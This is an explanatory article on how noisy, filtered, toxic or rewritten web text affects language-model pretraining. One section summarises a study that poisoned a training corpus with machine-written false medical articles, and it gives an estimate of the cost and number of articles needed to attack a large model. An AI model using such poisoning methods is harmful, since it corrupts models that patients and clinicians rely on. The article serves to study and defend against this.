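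They also added text much worse than a typical web page, including random strings of letters and extra web pages with their words shuffled. Among models with 330 million parameters, those trained on up to several times as much shuffled text as normal text eventually did better than those trained without it. A shuffled page about France may still contain "Paris", so a model can learn that the two words go together. The smallest models trained on shuffled text never caught up with those trained without it, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier finding that junk uses up a model's limited capacity.

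The paper proves a similar result for a simple linear model that learns several tasks at once. Its lowest possible error is

$$\text{error} = \sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho} \sigma_j^2 + \text{noise},$$

where $\rho$ is the number of patterns in the tasks, $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_\rho$ are their strengths from strongest to weakest, and $r$ is the number of patterns the model has room for. A model with room for every pattern can learn the junk without losing anything useful. A smaller model has to leave out the weakest patterns.

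The proof assumes that the model can tell from the input which task it is doing. This is easy with random letters, but a homework site and a textbook can contain the same question about the braking car, word for word. The result therefore doesn't show that a large model can keep homework mistakes separate from textbook answers.

The team compared unfiltered text with text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules on larger samples to see whether the result would hold for a full-sized corpus. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample before unfiltered text gave better results, about three passes through the 2-billion-token sample and about ten through the 10-billion-token sample. Larger models needed fewer passes. An 80-million-parameter model never did better with unfiltered text on the largest sample.

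From these trends, Mohri and colleagues predict that training on the whole 240-trillion-token pool would beat training on its filtered version at about $10^{30}$ operations. That is roughly 2,000 times their estimate of $5 \times 10^{26}$ for the largest current training runs, and they cite a forecast that the largest runs will reach $10^{29}$ by 2030. In one version of the projection, which assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, $10^{30}$ operations would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters on the whole pool about 42 times over. The projection is very uncertain because the full pool is 24,000 times the size of the largest sample, and it gives developers little reason to stop filtering now.

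### When filtering removes more errors than correct answers

Mohri and colleagues make an exception for text that gives a false answer in the same context as a true one, and they compare such text with wrongly labelled data. They expect a model trained often enough on "The capital of France is Copenhagen" to learn the wrong capital.

They explain when a filter helps by treating a large, well-trained model's prediction as a weighted vote:

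$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, y_i = y} s(x, x_i)}{\sum_j s(x, x_j)}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is a possible answer, and $s(x, x_i)$ measures how similar the question is to training example $x_i$, whose answer is $y_i$. Examples that resemble the question more closely have more influence on the prediction.

Suppose the correct answer has a probability $p$ before filtering. Its probability afterwards is

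$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,r},$$

where $r$ is the share of wrong answers that the filter keeps, divided by the share of correct answers that it keeps. Both shares give more weight to examples similar to the question. If a filter keeps a quarter of the wrong answers and half of the correct ones, $r$ is 0.5.

| Correct answer before filtering | After, if $r$ = 0.5 | After, if $r$ = 1 | After, if $r$ = 2 |
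|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 57% | 40% | 25% |
| 95% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

The filter helps only if $r$ is below 1. A filter that can't distinguish the true car pages from the false ones has an $r$ of 1 for that question and changes nothing, however much other text it removes. A filter that drops short answers such as "50 m." but keeps the false explanation would have an $r$ above 1 and would make the model less accurate. A very strict filter may also remove nearly all the correct answers to an obscure question.

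The table also shows that a filter can't help much if most answers are already correct. To find out whether they are, the team chose four MMLU subjects, searched the crawl for pages with the same keywords as the questions, and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer.

| Subject | Average pages in support | Average pages refuting | Average pages that did neither |
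|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 20.72 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 27.55 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 24.47 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 25.53 |

Supporting pages outnumbered refuting ones by at least twelve to one, which is good evidence that the crawl is mostly accurate on these subjects. But the team called the study very brief, and they looked for subjects with rare keywords, which probably appear more often in specialist writing than in homework threads. A page that uses the wrong formula for a braking car has no rare word to search for, and it may never state a general fact that could be counted as supporting or refuting a claim.

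The experiments also can't show the effect of copied mistakes. The smallest sample contains about one in 358,000 tokens of the full pool. If the same mistake appeared on twenty pages in the pool, about one in 18,000 samples of that size would include any of those pages. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that duplicates are rarer in their samples than in the full crawl, though they don't expect this to change their general conclusions.

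### Why low loss doesn't show that a model is truthful

As the earlier example of 100 homework questions showed, a model can lower its loss by matching how often people give an answer, even if that makes it overconfident. C4 and FineWeb-Edu are filtered web text, and they probably contain some of the same popular mistakes as the training samples.

The average loss can also hide large errors on a few questions. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the correct answer to a question that many people get wrong. If a model gives those tokens a probability of 10% instead of 60%, the loss on each rises by about 1.8. The average loss rises by 0.000018, far too little to notice beside a loss of 3.37.

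Loss also predicts other abilities imperfectly. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) describes models trained on abstract data before language. They had a higher loss on ordinary text than models trained on language alone, but after further training they did better on questions that require several steps. On one set of these questions, the score rose from 38.1 to 42.0.

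Mohri and colleagues also gave their models three tests of common sense and elementary science. The results were noisier than the losses, but the trends were roughly the same. None of these tests measures calibration, and the team did no post-training, so we can't tell from the study whether an assistant built on unfiltered text would be more overconfident or more inclined to agree with users.

### Why classifier filters raise test scores

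Better test scores don't show that a filter has found more truthful text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that compare web pages with a small reference set of good text. One of its reference sets came from the same two sources as the DCLM classifier's.

The researchers trained 350-million-parameter models on the highest-scoring pages. With most reference sets, stricter filtering improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. If the filter worked by finding pages like the reference text, the models should also have become better at predicting that text. They did at first, but very strict filtering made them worse. With two of the reference sets, they ended up predicting the reference text less well than a model trained on unfiltered text.

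This happens because the classifier scores a page by the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}{p_{\text{web}}(x)},$$

which compares how common that kind of page is in the reference set with how common it is on the web. Suppose worked explanations make up 2% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web, while chatty replies make up 10% of both. The ratio is 20 for explanations and 1 for chatty replies. The classifier prefers explanations, even though the reference set has five times as many chatty replies. A strict filter therefore selects pages that resemble only part of the reference set, mainly the part that looks least like the ordinary web.

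The researchers found that this part was also the most similar to the test questions. They then divided one reference set into ten groups by classifier score. Stricter filtering steadily improved the models' predictions of the highest-scoring group but eventually made their predictions of the lowest-scoring group much worse. In another experiment, they expanded a reference set until it was large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it reached 50.1% accuracy, compared with 53.8% for a model trained on the top 1% of web pages selected with that set as the reference.

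Nait Saada and colleagues also proposed a test of whether one collection of text is better than another. A model trained on the better collection should predict even the worse collection more accurately than a model trained on the worse one. When they made text worse by shuffling the words in some documents, collections with fewer shuffled documents mostly passed. Collections chosen by classifier score did not show this pattern, and they concluded that the score mostly reflects style or subject.

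### Adding false medical articles

Adding known errors to a corpus tests their effect more directly than filtering does. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) treats factual errors in training text as a cause of hallucination, but it also cites work in which models performed well despite low or moderate noise in worked reasoning. The effect therefore depends largely on the kind of error and how often it appears.

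A team at New York University added false medical text to The Pile and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to TechSpot, the team chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and had GPT-3.5 write convincing misinformation about them. In some versions of the corpus, they replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text with this misinformation. The resulting models made more false statements about the targeted topics and produced more harmful content on other medical subjects.

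The team then lowered the share of misinformation to just 0.001% of the training data, and more than 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. The news report gives no error rate for a model trained on the clean corpus, so we can't tell from it how much of the 7% came from the false articles. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the study's neurosurgeon Eric Oermann works, reports that this amount of misinformation significantly increased the risk of medical harm.

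False documents that make up a tiny share of the whole corpus can make up a much larger share of the documents on a single topic. The 60 topics appeared in about 4.5% of The Pile's documents, an average of 0.075% each. If false documents made up 0.001% of the corpus and were all about one average topic, about one in 75 documents on that topic would be false. Answer sites could have a similar effect, because they are a small part of the web but may supply most of the pages about a particular homework exercise.

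The team estimated that 40,000 articles would be enough to attack a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, and that generating them would cost less than $100. At a dose of 0.001% of the training tokens, that is about 500 tokens per article.

A page of homework mistakes is probably less harmful than one of the false medical articles. Those articles were fluent and written to mislead, and articles on the same topic presumably supported each other. They were more like the consistent false rule in Krestnikov's experiments than like scattered mistakes. On a homework site, someone may post the right answer below the wrong one. A popular misconception is more like the medical attack because many people believe and write the same falsehood.

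The damaged models scored about as well as undamaged ones on five medical benchmarks. An ablation that removed answer sites and compared only benchmark scores could miss the same kind of damage. Neither changing the prompt nor fine-tuning on instructions repaired the models, but a program that checked their output against a database of medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation.

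### Adding posts from a toxic forum

The closest thing to a test of a single forum is the 4chan experiment in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers kept about 20 billion tokens from C4 and added 4chan posts, raising their proportion from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on each mixture. Because the amount of clean text stayed the same, any damage had to come from the added posts, not from a shortage of clean text.

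The base models became more toxic as the team added 4chan posts, up to a proportion of 20%. But after the team tried to correct the models' behaviour, those trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than those trained only on C4. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one of the team's two tests.

| Correction | C4 only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
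| Fine-tuning on example replies | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering changes a model's internal activity while it generates text. The researchers found a direction in that activity associated with toxic text and shifted the activity the opposite way. Strong steering made the model much less toxic but worse at predicting ordinary text. In the model trained with 4chan posts, it raised the loss from 2.62 to 3.23, while weak steering raised it only to 2.65. The benefit of adding 4chan text was greatest at about 10% and shrank at higher proportions.

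The team explain this by how models store concepts. A model has fewer internal dimensions than concepts, so a concept it rarely sees may share a direction with unrelated ones. In tiny artificial models, adding examples of a rare pattern gave that pattern a more separate direction. When language models were trained with 4chan posts, simple classifiers could recognise toxic text from the models' internal activity slightly better. A more separate direction lets a developer suppress toxicity with less damage to the rest of the model's behaviour.

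Some careless homework answers might help in the same way, by teaching a model more clearly what to avoid. This seems plausible for muddled reasoning or bad spelling, but less so for factual errors. Toxic posts usually contain recognisable words, whereas a wrong answer such as "It travels 100 m" looks just like a correct answer to a different question. The team measured toxicity and general ability, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with wrong answers.

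### Rewriting pages as questions and answers

A developer can have a language model rewrite a poor page instead of removing it. The model may rephrase the text in cleaner prose or reformat it, for example as a list of questions and answers. The developer then filters the results and adds them to the corpus.

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a method that both rephrases and reformats text. The team used reinforcement learning to train the rewriting model to produce text that was well written and faithful to the original page. In tests using models with 400 million parameters, leaving out reformatting lowered scores on world knowledge by 4.6% and on common sense by 2.6%, while leaving out rephrasing lowered the score on HellaSwag by 4.0%. The rewriting model was much less useful without reinforcement learning.

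*It's All Training* (2026) reports a larger gain from a corpus made entirely of synthetic text, including questions and answers. The team trained three 600-million-parameter models of the same design, one on this corpus, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDF documents. The Wikipedia and PDF models couldn't produce valid multiple-choice answers until the team fine-tuned them on conversations and exam questions. Even after that, the model trained on synthetic text scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones.

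One reason is that a model can be trained on a fact without being able to use it in an answer. Suppose a page contains the sentence "Rosa Lind, who grew up in Oslo, designed the bridge." Training on that sentence teaches a model to predict "designed the bridge" after Lind's name. To answer "Who designed the bridge?", the model has to produce the name after a description of the bridge, which the sentence doesn't train it to do. A rewritten page that includes this question and its answer does train it to do that. Several differently worded questions about the same fact should make the fact easier to recall in new contexts.

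This explanation fits the loss in world knowledge when the team left out reformatting, but neither experiment isolates it. The synthetic corpus differed from Wikipedia in its facts as well as its format, and the model that wrote it may have added its own knowledge. The format could also teach overconfidence. If every question in a rewritten corpus has a confident answer, a model trained on it gets no more practice at saying "I don't know" than it would from a homework site.

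The more faithful the rewriting, the more likely errors are to survive. A faithful version of the false car page might read "Question: How far does the car travel? Answer: 100 m." The spelling and layout would be better, but the answer would still be wrong, and the comment pointing out the mistake might be gone. A rewriting model that solved the problem itself could replace the answer with 50 m, but the new page would then contain that model's knowledge instead of the student's. The 2026 paper on rewriting warns that this makes it hard to tell how much a trained model has learned from the original pages.

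Correcting the answers may still be the better choice for homework pages. If 40 out of 100 pages are wrong and a rewriting model can solve 90% of the problems, faithful rewriting leaves 40 errors, while replacing every answer leaves 10. But those 10 errors all come from one model. If it makes the same mistake on every problem of a certain type, many pages will contain the same wrong answer, which does more harm than scattered mistakes.

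Ratings of the rewritten text may not reveal such problems. In *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not*, Shin and Kim (2026) turned recordings of 40 Korean conference sessions on medicine and finance into questions and answers. They tried the process with and without rewriting the transcripts, and with and without filtering the results. Four language models and six human experts all rated the version with both steps highest, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

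The researchers then gave each version to six models as reference material and measured how accurately they retrieved information. The version with both steps did no better than the version with neither, and rewriting the transcript lowered accuracy by 0.061. The models had this text available while answering but did not train on it, so the result may not apply to pretraining.
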